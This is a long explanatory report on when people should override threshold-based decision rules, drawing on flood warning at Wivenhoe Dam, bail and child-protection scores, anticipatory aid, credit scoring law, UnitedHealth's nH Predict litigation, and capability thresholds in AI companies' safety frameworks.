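Sales forecasts are much easier to check, because a company soon finds out how much it sold. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose planners could change the computer's figure. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average.

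Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. A planner who doubles a forecast probably has a specific reason, such as a supermarket promotion that the software doesn't include. One who raises it by 3% may only feel that the number looks a little low.

Raising a forecast was also much less likely to improve it than lowering it. Planners who raised a forecast moved it in the wrong direction more often, for example from 1,000 to 1,100 units when the company then sold 950. Fildes and colleagues interpret this as a general bias towards optimism. Flood officers may tend to forecast too high or too low, depending on which mistake people punish more. A flood service should therefore measure how often raising and lowering each improve forecasts on its own rivers, rather than assume that lowering is safer.

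These were adjustments to the forecast, so one that improves accuracy improves a warning decision only if it moves the forecast across the warning threshold. Small adjustments can do that when the forecast is already close to the threshold, but in the sales data small adjustments most often did harm.

### River forecasters against machine learning

*The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-learning models with the working forecasts of the California Nevada River Forecast Center, where human forecasters work with a conventional hydrological model and can correct for its errors and for poor input data. According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's science magazine, the comparison covered 50 locations between 2012 and 2022, with forecasts from one to 96 hours ahead.

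The centre's forecasts were better overall for both river flow and flood alerts, even though the researchers gave the machine-learning models observed rainfall while the centre had to rely on biased weather forecasts. Tran and colleagues describe the centre's forecasts as consistently better at lead times up to 96 hours, although Eos reports that the machine-learning models could do better at very short lead times.

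But the centre also used a different hydrological model from its competitors, which could account for some or all of its lead. Isolating the forecasters' contribution would require comparing the centre's raw model output with the corrected version for the same floods. The study doesn't record how often anyone overrode a warning threshold, so even that comparison would only measure the effect of adjusting forecasts.

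*Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* compared a machine-learning model with official forecasts from the US National Weather Service, which experts produce using a physics-based model. The official forecasts were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the machine-learning model was more accurate after that. In the California and Nevada study, by contrast, the human-led system had its clearest advantage at longer lead times. The results may differ because the studies used different machine-learning models, and differences in the rivers or the rainfall data may also have contributed. The two studies give little basis for a general rule about how far ahead a forecaster's judgement is most useful.

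### Why overrides are hard to score

One difficulty in judging an override is that acting can prevent the event. Suppose an officer overrides the rule and closes a sluice, and the street behind it stays dry. If the service counts only flooded streets, it will record a false alarm, although a gauge on the river side of the sluice may show that she was right. Drought aid is harder to judge because, if early payments keep families fed, the figures will not include the hunger that the payments prevented.

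In other cases, the decision itself prevents anyone from observing the outcome needed to judge it. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence on release, so nobody can see whether the judge was right to detain him. In the bail study, 83% of defendants were released at some point before trial, but the outcomes for the other 17% are missing. The share of judges who did worse than the tool could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the detained defendants would all have behaved well or all badly.

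Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. In an invented example, three judges see similar groups of low-scoring defendants and release 80%, 90% and 95% of them. Misconduct among the released defendants is 16%, 18% and 19%. Misconduct rises by two percentage points for every ten-point rise in the release rate, so a judge who released everyone would see a rate of about 20%. That figure is an estimate for the whole group, including the defendants whom some judges detained. It assumes that the trend continues up to 100% release, but the researchers got similar results with several ways of extending it.

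| Decision | What people can observe later | What remains unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuing a flood warning | Whether the river flooded | Damage without the warning |
| Closing a flood barrier | The water level outside it | Damage with the barrier open |
| Releasing drought aid early | Rainfall and harvests | Hunger without the aid |
| Not investigating a report of neglect | Later reports about the family | What an investigation would have found |
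| Detaining a defendant | Almost nothing about misconduct | What the defendant would have done if released |

Flood warning is one of the easier cases to evaluate, because a warning doesn't affect whether the river floods. A service can therefore compare how often floods followed forecasts of similar strength that officers did and did not override. Suppose a service with a 20% threshold has 200 separate forecasts between 10% and 20%. Its officers override the threshold and act on 40 of them, and 12 floods follow (30%). Floods follow 16 of the other 160 (10%). The officers have picked out the more dangerous cases, and the flood rate in those cases is above the owner's break-even rate of 20%. At her costs, the overrides gained 400,000.

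If floods had instead followed 14% of both groups, the officers would have chosen no better than chance and lost about 6,000 per override. To learn this, the service would have needed the outcomes of the forecasts that officers left alone, as well as those they overrode.

A comparison like this requires many cases. An officer whose upward overrides only break even, with a true success rate of 20%, still has about a one in five chance of seeing six or more floods in 20 overrides, an apparent success rate of at least 30%. Combining all officers' records gives a more reliable estimate for the service as a whole, but it can hide large differences between individuals, as an average over the bail judges would have done.

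### Where judgement has helped

Human judgement has helped when people had information that the model lacked and that information predicted the outcome. Extra information alone was not enough, since both the better and the worse bail judges saw information that the tool did not use. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predicted little.

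Recent events misled the weaker judges too. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, without detectably reducing misconduct. A flood officer who warns earlier because a neighbouring region flooded last week may be making the same mistake. She has a much better reason to warn early if the same storm is now moving towards her river and the forecast doesn't already reflect that.

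An officer can easily count the same evidence twice. If she raises a forecast because the ground is saturated, but the model already includes soil moisture, her correction makes the forecast worse even though her observation is correct. She therefore needs to know which inputs the model uses as well as what is happening on the river.

Seeing the evidence directly also helps. The call workers in Allegheny County could still consult the original records, and they had learned to make decisions before the county introduced the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both probably helped, but they could not test either explanation. New staff who have always worked with a score might do worse. The tool gave no explanation of its scores. Showing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led workers to trust the summary and stop checking the records.

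People tend to be better at gathering information than at combining it, so a fact that comes up repeatedly belongs in the model. If leaves block the same culvert every autumn, the developers can add a seasonal correction and test it on past floods, and every officer will then apply it the same way. They can't do this for a tree that fell across the culvert an hour ago, so an officer who has seen it has a good reason to override the model.

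## Writing an override procedure that people will use

An officer who has seen a tree across a culvert can use that knowledge only if the service lets her act on it in time. A written procedure has to set out who may override the rule, on what grounds, by when and with whose agreement, and who is responsible for the result. It also has to protect her career well enough that she will override the rule when she should.

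Nobody appears to have compared override procedures in flood warning or humanitarian funding, so a service has to draw on manuals in use and research in other fields. One of the most detailed manuals is Seqwater's *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation at Wivenhoe Dam* (2024), which covers the dam at the centre of the Brisbane litigation and Somerset Dam upstream.

### Who may override, and how often

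Several flood engineers may be on duty at Wivenhoe, but only one at a time can hold the senior role and approve the plan for releasing water. That engineer must have the qualifications, experience and training set out in the manual. Having one person decide avoids arguments over whose view counts. But someone else may notice the reason to override, so anyone on duty should be able to propose one.

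Training is a more practical requirement for permission to override than a good record of past decisions, because flood officers see too few close cases to establish one.

Another option is to ration overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has a fixed number of them. With *k* overrides and *t* cases left, including today's, she should use one today only if

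gain today ≥ V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1)

Here V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining cases. The right-hand side is what she gives up later by having one fewer override. For example, if she has two cases and one override left, and overriding in the second case would gain 9,000 on average, she should pass up any gain below 9,000 today.

A cap on overrides makes sense when something is scarce, like the housing places in St. Louis that Pokharel and colleagues studied. But overriding a flood threshold doesn't usually use up anything needed for the next flood, so a cap would only make officers pass up worthwhile overrides. The St. Louis caseworkers overrode most often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that. If flood officers under a cap also overrode more often early in the year, they might have no overrides left when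 a town flooded later.

### Grounds for an override

An open clause such as "professional judgement" covers unforeseen events but gives a reviewer little to check, while a closed list is easier to check but will eventually leave out something important. The Wivenhoe manual uses both. When the river below the dam is low, engineers normally wait at least 30 minutes between half-metre openings of a gate, because a sudden rise could endanger people downstream. They can wait longer on their own judgement, but they can shorten the interval only if the dam is at risk, if water may overtop the gates, or if they need to save stored water or reduce flooding downstream. The last ground is so broad that it could apply in most floods.

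Vague words cause a similar problem. The manual defines "judged likely" as "sufficiently certain to occur" in an engineer's professional judgement, which one engineer could take to mean 60% and another 90%. Another clause applies when heavy rain returns while engineers are draining the flood storage. They switch to one strategy if they judge the lake unlikely to exceed 75 m, and to another if they judge it very likely to. Read literally, neither condition covers a lake that is likely but not very likely to exceed 75 m. A procedure should define such words with numbers and cover the whole range from 0% to 100%.

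The Environment Agency's guide lists possible reasons for overruling a recommendation. The prototype tool that Dale and Wicks describe asks the officer four questions. Three can change a "no" to a "yes", and the other, about a community tired of false alarms, can change a "yes" to a "no". Limiting each reason to one direction is useful because it stops an officer from using the same fact to justify either decision.

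Some of the listed grounds are weak. One ground in the tool is that the officer wants to use the event for public relations, but residents who see a barrier go up will reasonably conclude that a flood is likely. The guide also lists a known bias in the forecasts, but notes that staff may need to adjust the threshold or improve the model instead. Those fixes are better because an override leaves the bias in place for the next forecast.

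A good test for an override is whether the officer can name a specific fact about this case that the model doesn't use and that a colleague could check. The blocked culvert passes this test, but the model's failure last week doesn't. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people discounted an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it did better than the human alternative. A service should therefore expect some poorly founded overrides after a missed flood.

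### Deadlines, agreement and responsibility

The service can work out the deadline by counting back from the flood's arrival. If the water will arrive at 06:00 on Thursday, a barrier takes 12 hours to put up, and the crew needs a two-hour margin, someone has to decide by 16:00 on Wednesday. A second limit, such as two hours after an officer proposes an override, prevents people from waiting until Wednesday afternoon. If nobody decides in time, the rule applies.

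An override procedure could let the officer act alone, or require her to inform someone, get a colleague's agreement, or get permission from an outside authority. Each person who must agree adds delay. Under the manual, the senior engineer may close Somerset Dam's sluice gates in certain conditions to protect Wivenhoe. She must make reasonable attempts to inform the heads of Seqwater and the state water department, but the clause doesn't require their consent. The manual has a separate process for authorising procedures it doesn't contain. A flood service could similarly let officers act alone on listed grounds and require approval for anything else, as long as the approver also has a deadline.

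The procedure should also specify who will defend the decision afterwards. The appeal judgment in the Wivenhoe case runs to 324 pages, according to the Australian Water Association's *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (2021). Few people would override a rule if they expected to defend themselves in a case like that. Before the flood season, the head of the service could promise in writing that the service will take responsibility for any override made on a listed ground and before the deadline. The officer would still be responsible for what she recorded and for considering the evidence. Such a promise can protect her from her own managers, though it can't bind a court.

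### A band in which someone must decide

Suppose a town can put up a temporary barrier for 60,000 and prevent 300,000 of flood damage. The cost-loss threshold is 20%. On Tuesday the forecast gives a 15% chance of a flood on Thursday, so under the rule the town doesn't put up the barrier. A farmer then reports a blocked side channel that the model doesn't include. The officer estimates that such a report is twice as likely when a flood is coming as when one isn't. This doubles the odds from 15:85 to 30:85, a probability of 26%. On that estimate, doing nothing costs 78,000 on average, compared with 60,000 for the barrier.

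A decision band makes the rule binding for very low and very high forecasts and requires a named person to decide on those in between. The stronger the evidence officers usually receive, the wider the band should be. Suppose the threshold is 20%, or odds of 1:4. A report that doubles the odds raises an 11% forecast to the threshold, and one that halves them lowers a 33% forecast to it. If reports are usually this strong, the band should run from about 11% to 33%. If officers sometimes receive reports that quadruple the odds or cut them to a quarter, it should run from about 6% to 50%.

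The forecast of 15% is inside the band, so the officer can put up the barrier without breaking a rule. She has to give a reason whichever way she decides, which removes the extra effort that discouraged Polish counsellors from changing a profile. If she does nothing by the deadline, the 20% rule applies.

An officer with no new information should leave the decision to the rule, even within the band. Without further evidence, putting up the barrier at 15% loses 15,000 on average, and holding back at 30% loses 30,000.

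Wivenhoe's engineers have similar discretion at the end of a flood. They may stop releasing water when the lake is between 0.3 m below and 0.1 m above its normal full level, if they judge that the remaining inflow is likely to leave it full. They must stop once the lake is more than 0.5 m below that level.

### Cheap steps first

A service can also divide the action into stages, each with its own threshold. Suppose the town can load the barrier onto lorries and call in the crew on Tuesday for 6,000 of the total cost of 60,000. Unless it does this, it won't have time to put the barrier up on Wednesday. There is a 20% chance that Wednesday's forecast will give a 55% probability of flooding, and an 80% chance that it will give 5%.

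Without the farmer's report, doing nothing on Tuesday costs 45,000 on average. Preparing, and then finishing the barrier only if the forecast rises to 55%, costs

6,000 + 0.2 × 54,000 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 300,000 = 28,800

With the report, preparing and waiting costs about 41,000 on average, still well below the 60,000 for putting up the whole barrier on Tuesday. This assumes that the report and Wednesday's forecast are independent evidence. If Wednesday's forecast will always be either 55% or 5%, preparation is worthwhile whenever Tuesday's forecast is above about 8%. So the rule can prescribe preparation at 15%, and the officer doesn't have to override it.

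Humanitarian agencies already work this way. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the World Food Programme's schemes begin with steps such as servicing weather gauges and updating emergency plans, while evacuation becomes acceptable only as the danger grows. In Peru, the Red Cross could start long-term preparations when a seasonal forecast gave a 40% chance of rainfall in the highest tenth of past events, four times the usual chance. Shorter-range forecasts could then trigger further steps.

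A step that costs almost nothing should have a threshold low enough that officers don't need to override it. In an example from the English guide, the forecast gives an 8% chance of flooding three days ahead, but the threshold for mobilising staff is 10%. Dale and Wicks suggest that an officer could override the threshold because the cost is negligible and the staff would get some practice. If the cost really is negligible, the threshold should be lower than 8%.

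Staging doesn't help if the flood arrives before the second forecast. Frequent preparation can also be expensive. If the town loaded its lorries twelve times a year, it would spend 72,000 on preparation alone, and the crew might start to ignore the calls.

### Different rules for acting and holding back

An upward override of the barrier rule wastes at most 60,000, but a mistaken downward one can cost as much as 240,000, the damage minus the price of the barrier. Upward overrides break even if 20% of them are right, while downward ones need 80%. The town could therefore let the duty officer put up the barrier alone but require a colleague's agreement to leave it down when the rule calls for it.

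Suppose officers make ten proposals to hold back when the forecast is 30%. In five cases they have good evidence that the real chance is only 10%, so each override saves 30,000 on average. In the other five, their evidence is worthless and each override loses 30,000, so the gains and losses cancel. If a second officer blocks four of the bad proposals and one of the good ones, the remaining five overrides save 90,000 in total. The second officer's judgement has to be at least partly independent, because someone who approves every proposal only delays the decisions.

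When an action is expensive and its threshold is high, the stricter check should apply to decisions to act. A service should also consider which kind of override its own staff make well. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County, for example, were better at adding investigations than at leaving them out. They also dropped about a third of the mandatory cases despite needing a supervisor's approval, so requiring a second person's agreement doesn't necessarily make overrides rare.

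The table gives the average cost of each design for the town on Tuesday.

| Design | Without the report (15%) | With the report (26%) | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% rule with no override | 45,000 | 78,000 | Ignores the report |
| Decision band | 45,000 | 60,000 | Officers may act on weak evidence |
| Staged actions | 28,800 | About 41,000 | Needs time between stages |
| Separate rules by direction | 45,000 | 60,000 | The second check adds delay |

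The town can combine all three designs. It could load the lorries automatically at 8%, use a band for the decision to put up the barrier, and, above 20%, require two people to agree before leaving it down. For a river that rises within three hours, the binding rule alone may be better.

### Changing what people have to explain

Officers may not use even a well-designed override procedure if they expect more blame for a false alarm than for following the rule. One remedy is to require them to give reasons when they follow the rule despite strong evidence against it, as well as when they override it. The service has to define strong evidence beforehand, for example as an upstream gauge above its danger level or a second model that gives more than twice the threshold probability.

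The English prototype already has a field for officers to justify their decision, whether or not they follow the recommendation. In the guide's example for the Colne Barrier, the officer follows the recommendation to close it and writes "B-C ratio is very high, softer factors considered". An officer could paste that into almost any record. Asking officers for the best evidence against their decision would make it harder for them to reuse a standard phrase.

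Reviewers should then examine all the overrides and a similar number of cases near the threshold in which officers followed the rule. They should write down what they would have done, using only the evidence available at the deadline, before they see the decision or the outcome. When the officer in the town's example is right to put up the barrier, no flood comes about three times in four, so reviewers who know the outcome may mistake a good decision for a bad one.

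Sharing responsibility can also help, but if two people sign, each may assume that the other has checked the evidence. So the record should show who verified the farmer's report and who made the decision.

### The log and the exercises

Software should save the model output, the time of issue and the versions of the model and threshold before anyone can edit the forecast. People then add any corrections, the decision, the reason for it and any proposals that the decision-maker rejected. Without those proposals, readers of the log can't tell whether officers disagreed with the rule or had nothing to add.

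Aid agencies could pool such records. In *Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action*, Amuron and Smith describe the Red Cross's Early Action Protocols, formal plans that set out triggers and responsibilities. The Anticipation Hub's trigger database already records which plans include a way to stop the action. If it also recorded how often anyone used that option, agencies could begin to measure downward overrides.

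Officers should also record their own estimate before they see the model's. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes "cognitive forcing", interface designs that make people think about a decision instead of accepting the computer's advice. Writing an estimate first is one way to prompt that thinking. A forecaster who runs the model can't avoid seeing its output, but the warning officer could first make an estimate from the gauges and radar.

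People may also stick too firmly to their first answer. In a laboratory study cited in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The service should therefore compare both estimates with what happened, and not treat the officer's first answer as the decision.

Exercises can test whether officers notice faults that are rare in ordinary work. A trainer might give each officer 20 archived floods and near misses, and plant an error, such as a gauge stuck at zero, in five of them. An officer who overrode all 20 recommendations would catch every planted error but could also replace 15 good recommendations with worse decisions, so the score has to count both the errors caught and the good recommendations overridden.

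### A date for revising the threshold

With a fixed review date, someone has to look at the threshold even if nobody has complained. Queensland's water minister approved the flood manual for North Pine Dam, near Brisbane, for a five-year period, according to the Queensland Government Gazette's *Approval of Flood Mitigation Manual (North Pine Dam) Notice (No 01) 2013* (2013). Wivenhoe Dam's first manual dates from 1968 and was not revised for 24 years. It has been revised twelve times since 2009. The December 2023 revision adopted most of the recommendations from reports on the 2022 flood, as well as lessons from staff training.

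In *Reimagining How Flood Warnings Can Inform Decision-Making and Community Actions*, Tran, Huan and colleagues go further and propose a system that learns continuously from past decisions, though this is an untested plan for future work. Continuous learning could improve the model, but changing the threshold after every missed flood would be a mistake. If a service correctly forecasts a 15% chance of flooding on ten separate occasions, there is an 80% chance of at least one flood, even with the threshold in the right place. An early revision makes more sense after a model update, or when officers keep overriding for the same reason.

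### Which parts have been tested

| Part of the procedure | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Answering for accuracy | Tested with students using an automated aid |
| Writing an estimate first | Related methods studied in other work, but no test found in flood warning |
| Staged actions | In use in humanitarian aid, but no comparison found with a single trigger |
| One decider, listed grounds, and different limits by direction | In use at Wivenhoe, effect unmeasured |
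| Decision band | Similar discretion in use at Wivenhoe, the probability version only reasoned |
| Planted errors | Used to measure doctors' mistakes, untested here as training for flood officers |
| Set revision date | In use at North Pine, effect unmeasured |
| Explaining why one followed the rule, blind review, and a promise of support | Only reasoned |

Of the untested steps, the log and the review of followed cases are the easiest to introduce because they don't change any warnings. The decision band is riskier, so it would be sensible to trial it for a season first without letting it affect real warnings.

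### Delay and bargaining

The strongest argument against allowing overrides is that the threshold was supposed to end the debate. Before Hurricane Irma, uncertainty about the storm's path delayed action despite a week of discussion. If officers can override the threshold, mayors and agency heads have a reason to phone them, and an official who dislikes the rule can ask for more evidence.

A time limit addresses delay only if the rule applies automatically when the limit expires. If a committee can extend its own deadline, it can still delay the decision. Even with an automatic rule, people may use all the time they have, so a two-hour limit could delay every close case by two hours. That delay matters little for a barrier with a day to spare, but a lot for a flash flood.

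Published grounds for an override make bargaining harder because a mayor has to offer a fact that someone can check. They also move arguments about priorities to when the rule is revised, which can be done when no flood is approaching. In 2013, for example, Seqwater stopped considering two low river crossings in its flood operations after input from stakeholders.

Some unfairness can remain even with both measures in place. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites research in which judges' discretion increased racial disparities in pretrial detention. If officers hear more often from residents of a wealthy district, they may override more often in its favour, even if every report is true. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* notes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the operator instead of the people affected. A flood service should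 give every district the same way to report a blocked channel, and compare override rates between districts.

Banning overrides would not remove discretion either. The Luxembourg municipality that Da Costa and colleagues studied developed its own shadow system where official alerts didn't meet local needs. Forecasters can also edit a forecast until it falls on the side of the threshold they want. Some hazards have no reliable trigger, so the Start Network relies on expert consensus to anticipate conflict, according to an article on ReliefWeb.

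The service can still make the permission temporary. The river gauge shows whether the water rose high enough to flood the town, so the service can calculate what the 20% rule would have cost in the same cases. If officers have done no better than the rule after 100 decisions in the band, the service should narrow the band or close it.

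## Scores that trigger decisions in credit, health insurance and AI development

An override procedure can name the person who decides, but that person's signature doesn't show whether they weighed the case or approved the computer's answer without reading it. The difference matters in law when a score helps decide whether someone gets a loan or keeps a place in a nursing home, because some legal protections apply only if no person really took part. These laws protect individuals whose data a computer has processed, so they don't cover most flood warnings, but an aid agency that uses a score to choose which households get cash may have to comply.

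### Credit: when producing the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

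Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. People subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about its logic. If the lender alone had made a decision, OQ could not have got that information from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain its method and the lender generally doesn't know it.

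In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a credit score. The German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated OQ's score automatically. The score significantly affected OQ because, according to the referring German court, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" if the score was too low. If a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

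The law prohibits such decisions unless national or EU law authorises them, the person has explicitly consented, or they are necessary for a contract. All three exceptions require safeguards. For decisions based on a contract or consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

The law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that only provide a score. Whether SCHUFA has made a decision now depends on how its customers use the score. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, the ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave, so a score that lenders treat as one factor among many might fall outside it. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice.

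Comparing applicants just above and just below a bank's cut-off is a better test of whether the score determines lending decisions than measuring the share of low scorers the bank refuses. Suppose two banks each refuse 97% of applicants below their cut-off. Most of those applicants are far below it, and a careful loan officer might have refused them anyway. If the first bank refuses 95% of those just below the cut-off and 10% of those just above it, the score is determining the outcome, because the two groups are almost equally risky. If the second bank refuses 60% and 55%, its staff are using other evidence.

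A minimum score for a loan is usually a permitting threshold, since the bank can still refuse an applicant who meets it. An override is therefore a loan to an applicant who scored below the minimum.

### What the law asks of the human

| Law | Main test | Position in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did automated processing alone produce a significant decision? | In force |
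| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Was there "meaningful human involvement" in the decision? | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Can people effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use? | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, according to *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules*, a post on the legal blog IPKat. A reviewer who has only the score will find it hard to show that her involvement was meaningful.

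The Act also loosened the rules on automated decisions. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Erskine-Fox, describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in written evidence to Parliament that the bill would remove an existing right for all decisions except those using "special category" data. That category includes health data, so a health insurer would usually still face the stricter rules.

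A minister can also make regulations that define what counts as meaningful human involvement in particular cases. This could give organisations clear standards, but a weak definition could allow a few seconds of checking to count as legal compliance. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, London's innovation office for local government, says that a competent person should review the decision in good time and that the review has to be more than a formality. An auditor can check all of these, for example by asking whether the review took place before the decision took effect.

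Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, as well as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

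A system could satisfy Article 14 even if people almost never override it. Counsellors in Polish job centres could change the profile the software assigned, but they had about five minutes per interview and almost never changed one. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It is harder to tell from the software's design whether those people have enough time and whether their managers punish them for disagreeing with its output.

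### Health insurance: a target tied to the prediction

UnitedHealth Group is the largest insurer in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US public health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' stays in nursing homes after they leave hospital. A tool called nH Predict compares each patient with six million others in a database and estimates how long that patient will stay.

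Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents setting targets for naviHealth's case managers, who had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Former case managers said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the length-of-stay target.

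The target applied to the total for all of a case manager's patients. One case manager in the article had 27 patients. If the tool predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days. A 1% margin would then allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group, which one patient who caught pneumonia could use up.

Case managers would also often miss such a target by chance alone. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays typically differ from them by about eight days (an invented figure). The total for 27 patients would then typically differ from the prediction by about 42 days, or 9%. A case manager who made every decision correctly would still exceed the 1% margin nearly half the time. The 2023 target counted patients who went back to hospital or home early, which gave case managers some slack, but one patient's early return to hospital is a poor reason to be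 stricter or more generous with another.

UnitedHealth told the reporters that it had not used the tool to deny care or given staff incentives to do so. NaviHealth said that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. It also said that supervisors would look at the reasons if someone missed the target, and would not apply the target to an individual patient's care.

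UnitedHealth Group gave a fuller account in its court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Its care coordinators can approve a longer stay but cannot deny one. A coordinator who can't establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to a physician, who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to help schedule these reviews, but they have the final say over the dates.

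The former employees and the company could both be right about much of this. Suppose physicians always deny 40% of the cases they receive and never look at the prediction. If a target leads coordinators to refer 200 cases instead of 100, denials rise from 40 to 80. The prediction would then have changed the outcome for 40 patients, even though a physician made every denial. Finding out whether this happened would require comparing referrals and review dates before and after the targets changed.

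Some evidence also suggests that a physician used the prediction directly. In 2019, according to records that STAT obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited an estimate of 16.6 days in concluding that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, and a federal judge later ruled that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. But Walter had a different insurer, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so her case is weak evidence of UnitedHealth's later practice.

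### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether the company kept a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

In March 2026, the *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, what it was meant to achieve, and whether its designers intended it to replace physicians' judgement. The company also had to produce records on its internal AI Review Board and on how care coordinators were evaluated, paid and disciplined. It did not have to hand over the source code. The personnel records may well be more useful than the code for judging whether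 people really make the decisions.

The order cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But naviHealth also took over managing these cases at the same time, so the increase could be due to naviHealth's staff or policies as well as the algorithm.

The court has deferred the main question, which is whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It gave the patients until 14 September 2026 to submit expert evidence for a class action, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. In August the two sides were still arguing over a late defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which can block claims over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The patients' lawyers opposed it in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*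 (2026).

The 90% error rate that news stories often attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The complaint also puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%, so 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high. A reversal also doesn't show that the tool caused the wrong denial, since a physician may have made the mistake without it.

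### AI development: safeguards tied to a capability

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, such as a model being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Each framework lists the safeguards the company must have in place if a model crosses a threshold. The thresholds are usually described in words, so staff have to judge from tests whether a model has crossed one, and the results may be inconclusive.

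Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry in July 2025, and its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. In the report published with each model, called a system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

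The cost-loss rule supports this approach. If safeguards cost one-fiftieth of the loss they would prevent, they are worthwhile once there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous enough to need them, whereas waiting for proof would require a probability close to 100%. The precaution was also a fairly small burden for OpenAI because it could still release the models. But a company that applies safeguards "just in case" has less reason to find out what its model can do, and so may be less prepared for the next threshold.

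Anthropic, a competitor, took a similar precaution in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before establishing that the model needed them. But in February 2026, version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped the pledge in earlier versions to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

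Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. It also said that its thresholds were more ambiguous than expected, because tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one. The new version replaces the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

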